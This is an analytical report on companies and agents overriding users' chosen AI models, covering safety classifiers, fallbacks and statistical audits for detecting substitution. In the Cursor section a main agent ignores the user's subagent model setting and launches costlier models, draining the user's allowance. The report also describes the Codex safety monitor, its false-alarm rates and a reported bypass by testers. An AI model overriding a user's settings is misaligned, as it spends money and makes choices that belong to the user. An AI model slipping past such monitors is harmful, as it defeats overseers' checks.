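Most customers would have saved a lot of money. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the prices. At peak times, a million tokens of new input cost 9 yuan on V4 Pro and 2 yuan on Flash, and a million tokens of output cost 27 yuan and 8 yuan. A customer who used 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month, all at peak times, would pay 1,440 yuan a month on V4 Pro and 360 yuan on Flash, assuming both models used the same number of tokens.

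DeepSeek also argued that nobody would lose any quality. In an email to API customers, which lionkor (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, posted on a discussion site, the company wrote that Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics". Its own published scores are less clear-cut:

| Test | V4 Pro, August 2026 | V4.1 Flash, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), no tools | 42.7 | 36.8 |
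| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 25.7 | 31.8 |

Flash was ahead on four of the five tests, and customers who ran agents had good reason to welcome it. Customers who asked the model hard questions without giving it a search engine or other tools had a reason to keep V4 Pro. That reason lasted only about five weeks, because by October 17 an updated Flash scored 42.6 on the test without tools, practically level with V4 Pro.

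Other objections did not depend on the scores. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a blog post from before the reversal, relays two from developers. One said that a team that had validated a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing Flash on live customers. The other ran education software and had to repeat a content-safety review after every model upgrade, because each new model differed in how closely it followed the safety instructions. Even if Flash were better, this developer would have had to complete another review by a deadline DeepSeek set.

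However, the developers' position has a weakness, because the name "deepseek-v4-pro" never guaranteed a fixed model. On August 13, DeepSeek replaced the preview version of V4 Pro with the finished one under the same name, so a team that ran its tests in July had already been switched to a different version once. The model customers defended in September had existed in that form for four weeks.

DeepSeek gave users of its smaller models no reprieve. It retired V4 Flash and an experimental version with vision on September 10, and it now sends requests for either name to V4.1 Flash. The experimental model had been available for 20 days. These redirects, much like xAI's, are announced replacements for retired models, and DeepSeek described them as temporary.

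DeepSeek and OpenAI both backed down within days because customers could see the swap and complain about it. A provider that made the same swap without telling anyone would probably have drawn only a few forum posts from confused customers.

### Cursor switches to a disabled model

A Cursor user had enabled only two models, GPT-5.5 and Codex 5.3, and set a hard spending limit of $50. When spending reached the limit, Cursor turned on Grok and continued the work with it. The user complained in *Switching models against my wishes*, and Cursor's staff confirmed the behavior. When people reached a usage limit, the editor switched them to another available model, at the time Grok, so they could keep working. Because of a bug, the switch ignored the list of disabled models and re-enabled Grok in the user's settings.

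Staff explained that the replacement used the allowance already included in the subscription and did not spend past the $50. Cursor had therefore respected the budget but not the choice of model. The user would have preferred the editor to stop and wait. They objected to Grok's owner, not to its price or quality, and pointed out that some organisations prohibit products from particular companies. For such an organisation, an excellent answer from a banned supplier is worse than an error message. This requires a hard constraint, because no bonus in a routing formula can express it.

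Cursor had intended to fall back to another model, but choosing one the user had disabled was a bug. Staff said that from version 3.14.7, Cursor asks the user to choose another model instead of switching to a disabled one. But someone who prefers GPT-5.5 and has never disabled Grok appears to have no such protection. Staff acknowledged that Cursor had no setting to make it stop when the selected model or the budget ran out, and they passed on the request for one.

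The thread also contains weaker claims. One user reported six unwanted switches and unexpected charges. Staff attributed the switches to the same bug but disputed the charges. Another user's model was still being switched in version 3.13.25, which staff had at first mistakenly said contained the fix. A third user read that SpaceX had bought Cursor and concluded that the editor favoured Grok to benefit its owner. That would explain the choice of fallback, but so would Grok's price or spare capacity, and the user had no evidence to distinguish between them. The complaint about Grok turning into Opus involved a switch away from Grok, which cost the user more, and came from the separate setting for building from a plan.

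It is also unclear whether users were notified. One remembered a message about the usage limit that had stopped appearing, after which the editor "just switches". If that is accurate, the fallback stayed the same from one version to the next, but users were no longer told that it had overridden their choice.

### When an agent chooses for other agents

In the cases so far, a company's software replaced a person's choice. An orchestrator can also replace the choice of the person it works for. The two complaints in *Parent agent overrides subagent model settings by explicitly passing model* are the best supported in this group, because the logs are consistent with the staff replies.

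The first user had set the model for Cursor's Explore subagent to Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, and then asked the main agent to work on two programming issues in parallel. The main agent started two background subagents and specified Claude Opus 4.6 with high reasoning for both. They used up the user's whole API allowance. Staff looked up the request ID and found that the main agent had requested Opus instead of Composer, and Cursor's servers had run the model it requested.

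It is questionable whether this user made an explicit choice. The setting applied only to the Explore subagent, and the main agent had started general-purpose ones. The setting was in the menu for subagents, so it was natural to read it as a choice for all of them, but Cursor's software didn't treat it that way. The second user did make an explicit choice, by writing a research subagent whose definition named Composer 2.5 Fast. That user posted the log of three calls in which the main agent started this subagent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead.

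Neither override saved the users money. The first user suspected that the main agent was picking the strongest model available. That is an inference, but a plausible one, because a stronger helper is useful to an agent that has to finish a task, and the agent has no reason to choose a weaker one unless someone has told it about the budget. The calls that started the subagents did name the model, but a user who believed the cheaper setting was in effect had little reason to check them.

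Until they had a fix, staff advised users to name the model they wanted in the prompt. They later changed the service so that the main agent should not pick a different model for its subagents unless the user asks for one in the prompt. This gives the user's written setting priority over the agent's choice, but the agent still has to judge what counts as a request. It could conceivably mistake a passing mention of Opus, such as a request for a comparison with Opus's earlier work, for an instruction to use that model.

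Sometimes a default overrides the orchestrator instead. The Codex user who lost the controls for subagents' models and effort levels had wanted the main agent to set them, but a catalogue supplied with the tool removed that ability. The evidence is one user's report, though a detailed one. The orchestrator can then still divide up a task, but it can't assign routine file searches to a cheap model and difficult reasoning to a strong one. The user has to either overpay for the searches by running every subagent on the strong model or accept worse reasoning from the cheap one.

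## Which choices have been overridden for safety?

A company that switches models for safety claims that the user had no right to the chosen model for that request, whereas a company that switches to save money overrides a choice it accepts was the customer's to make. If the safety claim is correct, the first condition for an override fails, because somebody who has agreed not to write malware has no authority to demand the strongest model's help with it. But the company has to judge the request from its text, usually with a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), and classifiers make mistakes. When a harmless request trips the classifier, the user loses a model they had every right to choose.

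OpenAI has overridden choices in this way for emotional conversations and computer security, and Anthropic has done so for several subjects, including AI research. In all three cases, much of the anger came from people who thought the classifier had misjudged them, or who realised they would never know if it had.

### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model when it detected signs of "acute distress", whichever model the person had first chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* explains that reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests and were harder to manipulate. By then, some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions, and OpenAI was facing a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of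 conversations with the chatbot (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*).

Tests of automatic model switching in ChatGPT began on the last weekend of September. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, published an explanation (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader trigger than acute distress. It chose a model for each message, so a person who had picked GPT-4o could get one answer from another model and the next from GPT-4o.

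The override may have been broader still in practice. The Decoder describes one user's technical tests, in which harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness often went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". This is an outsider's analysis, though other users reported similar results.

ChatGPT did not announce these switches, so people who had picked a model had their choice overridden without being told. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", but a user had to suspect a switch before asking, and a chatbot's answer about its own identity is weak evidence. The announcement earlier that month hardly counts as notice, since it mentioned only acute distress and many users would never have read it.

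Users also could not turn the routing off. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes one user who called the model menu "basically UI theater". About six weeks later, OpenAI's public question session on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 models drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical. According to The Decoder, users who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 were getting answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini" after they complained about work or described violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The override was now disclosed, at least for these answers, but users still objected because they wanted control as well as information. Many asked for an off switch for paying customers.

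Some false alarms are inevitable if the system is doing what OpenAI wants. Let p be the probability that the writer is in danger, H the harm that a more careful answer would prevent, and C the harm of switching somebody who is fine. Switching is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is a thousand times C, the system should switch any message with more than about a one in a thousand chance of coming from someone in danger. Nearly all the messages just above that threshold would come from people who are not in danger.

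The argument depends on C being small, and for some users it wasn't. Neurodivergent people and people under stress told OpenAI that they used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and relied on its stable manner, which the switches kept interrupting. The argument also depends on the replacement giving better answers to people in danger. OpenAI's tests of reasoning models support that, but they measured the models' behaviour, not how well the router picked the messages. The Reddit thread isn't enough to settle the question either, because its participants were unusually engaged users, and someone the router had helped in a crisis would be unlikely to post about it there.

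The switch that started the dispute can no longer happen, because OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Business, enterprise and education customers kept access the longest, using it in custom versions of the chatbot until April 3, 2026. OpenAI had already ended automatic switching to reasoning models for Free and Go users by rolling back the GPT-5 router. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still moves other users' emotional messages to another model.

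### Security work in Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming assistant Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious vulnerabilities by itself. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this ability but took precautions because it could not rule it out.

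One precaution was a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checked whether a prompt or an answer concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower reasoning model judged how dangerous it was. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to record each account's risky behavior.

OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as much dangerous activity as possible, which led to many false alarms. In OpenAI's published results from a deliberately difficult test, the second stage caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous, so about 63 of every 100 flagged prompts should have passed. It caught 88.8% of the model's dangerous answers, and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous.

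Those percentages do not carry over to everyday use. The test consisted of borderline cases and of attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and most real requests are easier to judge. However, dangerous requests are also much rarer in real traffic, which raises the share of flags that are wrong. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were dangerous, and a monitor caught 80 of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, it would flag about 500 harmless requests, and 86% of its flags would be wrong.

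Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the monitor in about ten hours. OpenAI responded that the monitor was one of several safeguards, and that anyone who got past it could still lose their account.

A week after the release, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan noticed partway through a day's work that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on the tool's logs, found an entry listing GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, and posted it on the discussion site Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). The entry is good evidence that GPT-5.2 answered, but it does not show whether the switch was caused by a correct flag, a mistaken one or a fault. The user also wrote that the problem came back after they verified their identity with OpenAI.

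OpenAI mentioned the routing in the system card, and its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on the day of the release, warned that the monitors might affect developers doing legitimate security work. But Codex did not tell users when it rerouted their requests, even if the monitor had flagged them wrongly. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reposted what appears to be a company statement promising to add notifications to every version of Codex, so that people would know about the rerouting and how to regain access.

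To regain access, users had to join Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who do defensive security work. One user complained in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* that joining required a government ID and a video selfie, on top of a $2,400-a-year subscription.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's account of the system, reports that the notices had appeared by the end of April. Repeated flags could now send every request from an account to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. Because the restriction applied to the user rather than the request, even a question about the colour of a button would go to the weaker model. Vaughan collects reports from people who said the system had flagged them for an entry in a machine-learning competition or for routine changes to an interface. These are the users' own descriptions of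 their work, but OpenAI's staff didn't dispute the interface case and thanked the user for a report that would help them tune the classifier.

When developers use OpenAI's models through the API, however, suspicious traffic produces an error message and is not sent to another model, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains. The developer therefore knows at once that the request was refused. But if a company doesn't give each of its end users a separate identifier, one person's suspicious requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

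OpenAI later brought its own apps closer to this approach. For the GPT-5.6 models with the extra safeguards, OpenAI holds a flagged answer while it runs another check, and Codex displays a message explaining the delay. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster and less capable. OpenAI promises that this control will not "silently switch models". If the check fails, the user sees that the content can't be shown. The user therefore still chooses the model, although an account with many recent flags may face a delay on every request, even those unrelated to security or biology.

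### AI research with Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for several sensitive subjects. If a classifier detected cybersecurity or biology, the request went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic treated one subject, "frontier LLM development", differently. This is the work of building the most advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across thousands of processors.

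For those requests, the original system card said that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it worse at the task. The card listed three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or existing weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

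Under these methods, the requested, displayed, served and billed models would all have been recorded as Fable 5, so the log that exposed the switch in Codex would have shown no discrepancy here. Yet the user was not getting the model that Anthropic had advertised. Cai and colleagues' list of what a dishonest provider might run includes a variant of the right model with extra training, which is close to what the third method produces.

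Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from the original card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They imply a heavy effect on those organisations. If the organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening its responses to at least 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still have been 3% or more.

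Anthropic had several reasons for restricting this work. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, and noted that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said the company also did not want to help foreign adversaries close the gap in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

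The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and readers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion", and described the company as "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argued that "secret sabotage" lent weight to the suspicion that AI companies talk up safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. He wrote that the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

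Howard proposed the reverse, that the laboratory with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access. He thought the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but a rival could use the top model to build a better one. His complaint about unequal access still holds, even though his remedy fails.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as those about security and biology already did. It revised the system card on June 11. The reversal resolved Lambert's complaint about concealment and part of Ball's, but not Howard's, since Anthropic could still use its best model for work on which outsiders got Opus. Mowshowitz thinks that this is acceptable, and that the company has legitimate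 reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable. He considers the serious mistake to be restricting the model without telling the user.

### Why Anthropic wanted the safeguard hidden

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's developer account made the case for hiding safeguards from users while abandoning the practice. When people see a refusal, they learn something about where the limit lies, and some of them will look for gaps. The developer can respond by setting the limit well short of the real danger, but it then catches many harmless requests as well. If the limit is hidden, users learn less about it, so the developer can set it closer to the real danger. Anthropic said that this would have let it release Fable 5 "quickly with very few false positives".

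Broad, visible classifiers can lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5's safeguards switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with those safeguards lifted, scored 88.0%. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, so the safeguards removed more than two thirds of the underlying model's lead over Opus 4.8. Ordinary work may trigger the safeguards less often than this test did.

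But secrecy made the supposed advantage hard to check. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, and if the hidden classifier had wrongly flagged a researcher, the researcher would have seen only a mediocre answer. Anthropic would have had to find such mistakes without reports from the affected users, who were best placed to notice them.

Secrecy also spread the harm beyond the 0.03%. Anyone who worked on language models and got a poor answer from Fable 5 would have had to wonder whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Those who did get a weakened answer might have built on it. A refusal delays an engineer by a few minutes, but bad advice about a training system could waste weeks before anyone traced the fault. Anthropic had published the policy, so the rivals it most wanted to hold back had the same warning as everyone else.

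Anthropic did not withdraw its claim that hidden safeguards can be narrower, but it concluded that users' right to know mattered more: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." The spokesperson who apologised to Goldman also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. Public anger presumably helped change the company's mind, since it had known about the tradeoff before the launch and reversed its decision only a day after it.

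### Automatic switching in the Claude apps

The rules that replaced the hidden safeguard apply in Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes them for Fable 5 and 5.1. Classifiers check every request. If one of them blocks a request, the app normally runs it again on an Opus model, displays a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. Blocked requests about biology now go to Opus 5, and those about offensive security techniques go to Opus 4.8.

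The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The early Gemini CLI similarly stayed on Flash for the rest of a session, but Claude shows the user a notice and lets them return to Fable from the menu. Switching back may not last, because the request that caused the first switch is still in the conversation and can cause another.

Users who would rather have no answer than one from a different model can turn automatic switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model. The Cursor user with the $50 limit wanted this option and couldn't get it. The setting prevents the system from replacing the user's chosen model, but it doesn't let the user overrule the safeguard and have Fable answer the blocked request.

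The classifiers also read everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services. Suppose the lawyer asks Fable to summarise a lease for a toxicology laboratory, and an attached schedule lists the substances the tenant will handle. The schedule could trigger a switch even though the lawyer typed nothing about toxicology. The notice would still appear, but the lawyer might struggle to work out what caused the switch.

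Users can also be charged for a classifier's mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or frontier development classifiers block before any output appears. It says that this discourages coordinated attacks, and that false positives are rarest in these categories. Requests blocked at that stage in other categories are free. Anthropic charges separately for the answer from Opus, at Opus's rates, so a biologist whose request is wrongly blocked may pay for both the refusal and a weaker answer.

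Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar rules for the next models down. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for certain biology and frontier development requests and to Opus 4.8 for riskier security work. Opus 5 falls back only for security work. Attempts to extract either model's private reasoning are refused rather than passed to another model.

Anthropic has also narrowed some of the checks. It updated Fable's biology classifier in August 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* links to an announcement that changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards would substantially reduce false positives.

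### Purpose, notice, exit and appeal

| | ChatGPT, emotional messages | Codex, security work | Fable 5, frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the override is meant to protect | Mainly the user | Possible victims of attacks | The public, though it also protects Anthropic's lead |
| Notice at first | Only if the user asked the chatbot | None in the tool | None to the user |
| Notice later | A mark on some answers | A message in the tool | A message and a labelled answer |
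| Exit for the user | None | Identity check | None at first, now a pause instead of a switch |
| Appeal | Public complaint | Feedback or support | Impossible at first, now a feedback form |

Of the three overrides, OpenAI's in Codex had the strongest reason behind it, because a mistake there could harm people who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI also had a serious reason in ChatGPT, but there it was overriding adults mostly for their own good, based on a few sentences. Anthropic's concern about unsafe competitors may well be sincere, but a company with no interest in safety would also want to stop its rivals from using its best model, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the rule. Anthropic therefore had more reason than OpenAI to be open about each intervention, yet it initially gave users the least notice.

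How users should be able to opt out of a safety override depends on who is at risk. An off switch available to everyone would defeat a safeguard against cyberattacks, so an identity check is a reasonable substitute, although honest users lose some privacy. In ChatGPT, an off switch would have satisfied most of the people who complained, but a person in a crisis might also use it. Anthropic's help pages describe verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists but, oddly, none for academics who study how to train language models. That gap is easier to explain if the restriction on AI development is partly meant to restrain competitors.

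Appeals are the weakest part of all three systems. Feedback sent through a button helps the company improve its classifier, but the user isn't guaranteed a decision. OpenAI warns that a thumbs-down will not immediately lift the extra checks on an account, and it tells people to contact support if their harmless requests are repeatedly blocked. API customers have clearer recourse because the limit on their access lasts seven days and they can ask support to restore it sooner.

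## How can an operator check and enforce a choice?

An operator who trusts the provider's report needs almost no effort to check which model answered. The less the operator trusts that report, the more work the check takes. An accurate report, placed where the operator would see it, would have revealed many of the overrides described so far. For instance, OpenAI did not falsify Codex's logs, and one user discovered the switch to GPT-5.2 just by turning them on.

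### What the provider reports

Anthropic's API shows how detailed such a report can be. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. When one does, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal unless the caller has opted into fallback. The refusal usually includes the category that caused it, such as "cyber" or "bio". It arrives as a successful response rather than an error, so a monitoring system that counts only errors would miss it. If the classifier acted before any output, the content is empty, and a carelessly written application might show the lawyer a blank page.

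A caller who would rather have another model's answer than a refusal can set the fallback parameter to "default". This delegates the choice to Anthropic, which picks a substitute for each category of refusal and can change its recommendations. The caller can instead name up to three substitutes from the list Anthropic publishes for the requested model, and the API tries them in order. Naming a substitute suits an operator who has tested one model and wants no other.

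Only a classifier can trigger this fallback. If the requested model is overloaded or the caller has exceeded a rate limit, the API returns an error and lets the caller decide what to do. An operator can therefore tell a switch made for safety from a capacity problem, which the Codex user could not do.

Suppose the law firm asks Claude Fable 5 to summarise the toxicology laboratory's lease and names Opus 4.8 as the fallback. A classifier blocks the request before Fable has written anything, and Opus answers. The response lists Opus 4.8 as the model, and its first content block records the handoff, including both models' names and the category "bio". A usage record lists both attempts with separate token counts, so the firm can also check the bill.

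The report is easy to misread when the answer is streamed. If a classifier stops Fable halfway through, Opus continues from the partial text, but the stream's opening event still lists Fable as the model. Software that takes the model's name from that event records the wrong model for the rest of the answer, so it has to read the handoff block or the final usage record instead.

### Turns without a handoff marker

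For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later turns straight to the model that took over the conversation, provided they also include the fallback parameter. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it saves the caller from paying for another attempt that a classifier would probably block. These later turns have no handoff block, because no model declined them.

If a classifier blocks the second turn of a ten-turn conversation and the rest take place within the hour, Opus will normally answer nine of the turns, but only one of those answers will have a handoff block. An application that counts handoff blocks would therefore credit Fable with nine answers, although it wrote only one. The eight unmarked turns might include questions about rent or parking that no classifier would have blocked.

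Software can still detect the switch in each unmarked turn, because the model field contains Opus's name and the usage record has an entry for a fallback and none for Fable. Developers cannot assume that a switched conversation stays switched. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort and warns that the API may try the requested model again at any time. A caller who wants Fable for the next question can presumably leave out the fallback parameter and accept the risk of another refusal.

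All this information goes to the developer's software. The lawyer learns about the switch only if the developer has programmed the application to show it.

### Keeping substitutes out of an evaluation

An unnoticed model substitution is especially damaging in an evaluation, which is meant to measure one model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes testing software called Inspect, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect handles Claude's refusals.

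Suppose that Fable would solve 90 of 100 tasks and Opus 80, and that a classifier blocks 20 tasks that are no harder than the others. With fallback on, Opus answers the blocked tasks, and the combined score is 88. With fallback off, Inspect by default treats a refusal like any other answer, so the blocked tasks typically score zero and the result is 72. Neither result matches the 90 that Fable would score without the classifier. Blocking a fifth of tasks is realistic, since the safeguards switched models in about that share of trials in Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

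Inspect's fail_on_refusal setting turns each refusal into an error, which lets the tester see that 20 tasks produced no valid measurement and that Fable solved 72 of the other 80, or 90%. By default, the first error stops the evaluation, so a tester who wants the remaining results must also tell Inspect to continue after errors. If the setting is on for the whole evaluation, it also applies to other models, such as one that grades the answers, unless the tester exempts them.

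If the tester allows fallback, Inspect records the requested model, the served model and the number of requests the substitute handled. It also records sticky turns, with an empty list of handoffs, which a simple count of markers would miss. According to Inspect's documentation, the API does not reveal the category of a refusal once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's own example includes the category. One of the two pages is probably out of date. The discrepancy affects Inspect's cost estimate, because Anthropic charges for only some categories of refusal and Inspect leaves the charge out when it lacks the category.

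### Signed reports

An accurate report can still be changed on its way to the operator. For example, LiteLLM's gateway often replaces the model's name in the response with the name the client requested. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes that the provider sign a statement linking the client's original request to the complete answer. If an intermediary alters either one, the signature no longer matches. Intermediaries that the client trusts can add signed records of their own changes. A client can also require a signature, and a service that cannot supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

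The signature protects an honest provider's report from a dishonest gateway, but Guan says explicitly that it does not prove which model weights produced the answer. A dishonest provider can sign a false statement. Song (2026) makes the same objection in *FlashProve-Next*, arguing that the signature comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

### Comparing answers with a reference

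An operator who doesn't trust the report can test the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that later audits build on. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and uses a statistical two-sample test to check whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

The test needs a measure of similarity between two answers. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. They then compute

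D = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose two reference answers agree at 6 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 4. Then D = 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. If the same model had written both sets, all three averages would be about 6 and D would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a D of 4, the auditor can repeatedly pool the answers, split them at random into two sets and recompute D. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a value of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

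With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were lower numerical precision and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. A difference does not prove fraud, because a watermark or an error in the sampling software also changes the distribution of answers.

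Cai and colleagues tried this test and five other methods in 2025, partly against providers who actively avoid detection:

| Method | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 50% accuracy in telling a model from its lower-precision copy, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model about itself | Models gave a family and a developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time |
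| Two-sample test | When a lower-precision copy wrote 20% of the answers, the test raised the alarm about as rarely as it would for an honest provider |
| Run a benchmark | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its lower-precision copy scored 77.8% |
| Always pick the most likely token and compare the texts | Across 100 prompts, commercial services never exactly matched a local copy |
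| Compare the probabilities assigned to each token | The strongest signal, but it varies with hardware and software, and many providers do not supply it |

A dishonest provider can defeat benchmarks even more simply by recognising their well-known questions and sending only those to the advertised model. The auditor then finds nothing wrong, while ordinary customers get the cheaper model.

A provider can make the comparison more precise by sharing its seed, the number that starts its random sampling. An auditor with a copy of the model can then repeat the sampling and compare the results directly. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such checks with two-sample tests, which only compare the overall distribution of answers.

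Most of these methods need a trusted copy of the model, which operators cannot get for closed models such as Claude. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that a statistical audit of a closed model can only compare an API's answers with its earlier ones. If somebody saved a set of answers when the operator approved the model, the audit can reveal that something has changed since, but it cannot show that the provider was serving the advertised model then.

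### When the substitute writes only some of the answers

A provider that replaces every answer is much easier to catch than one that replaces only a few. If a substitute model writes 5% of the answers, at random, an auditor needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of collecting at least one of them, because the chance that all 59 come from the original model is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.

The auditor still has to recognise that answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a formula for the number of queries that guarantees a given chance of success:

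n = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of answers that come from the substitute, and q is the probability of recognising one of those answers. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, an auditor who recognises all of the substitute's answers needs 60 queries by this formula, which slightly overstates the exact figure of 59. An auditor who recognises half of them needs 120 queries, and one who recognises a fifth needs 300.

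An honest provider's answers sometimes look odd too. If one in a hundred does, 120 answers will include at least one odd one about 70% of the time. A single odd answer therefore proves little, and the auditor has to show that there are more of them than an honest provider would produce. Halving the share of answers that come from the substitute model doubles the number of queries the auditor needs if the substitute's answers stand out clearly, and quadruples it if the two models' answers overlap heavily.

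Zhang, Zhang and Qin's own audit, IRIS, asks a model for random digits or strings. Models are poor at randomness, and each is biased in ways that help identify it. In a diagnostic on commercial models, detecting a 5% substitution took roughly 64 queries for a typical pair of models, and detecting a 40% substitution took 8. The full audit, which controlled false alarms more strictly, used 80 queries. For 218 of 272 pairs, it detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

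These calculations assume that the provider substitutes at random. If it substitutes only when its machines are busy, 59 queries sent at three in the morning will probably miss the substitution. An operator should therefore spread the queries over the day, or audit answers that customers have already received.

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, works with ordinary requests and addresses the problem that honest providers serve the same model with different undocumented settings. An unusual setting shifts nearly all answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few very unusual. The audit first removes the common shift and then counts the outliers.

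To do this, the auditor runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model and calculates

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The sums run over the tokens of the answer. For each token, s measures how improbable it is under the local model, H is the expected value of s at that point, and σ² is its variance. An answer that the claimed model could plausibly have written has a z near zero, and one full of words it would rarely produce has a high z. The auditor then adjusts one parameter, the sampling temperature, until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, and counts the answers whose scores remain above 3.

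The auditor sets the threshold for that count by running 16 to 19 honest configurations locally. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the audit raises an alarm only if more than 7 of 200 are outliers. Across 26 endpoints classed as honest in the API-TAIL study, the audit raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. After recalibration to tolerate the same honest settings, the older two-sample test never detected a 10% substitution in short answers.

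The power of the new audit depends heavily on the substitute. The table gives the chance of detection from 200 ordinary requests to an endpoint that advertises Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
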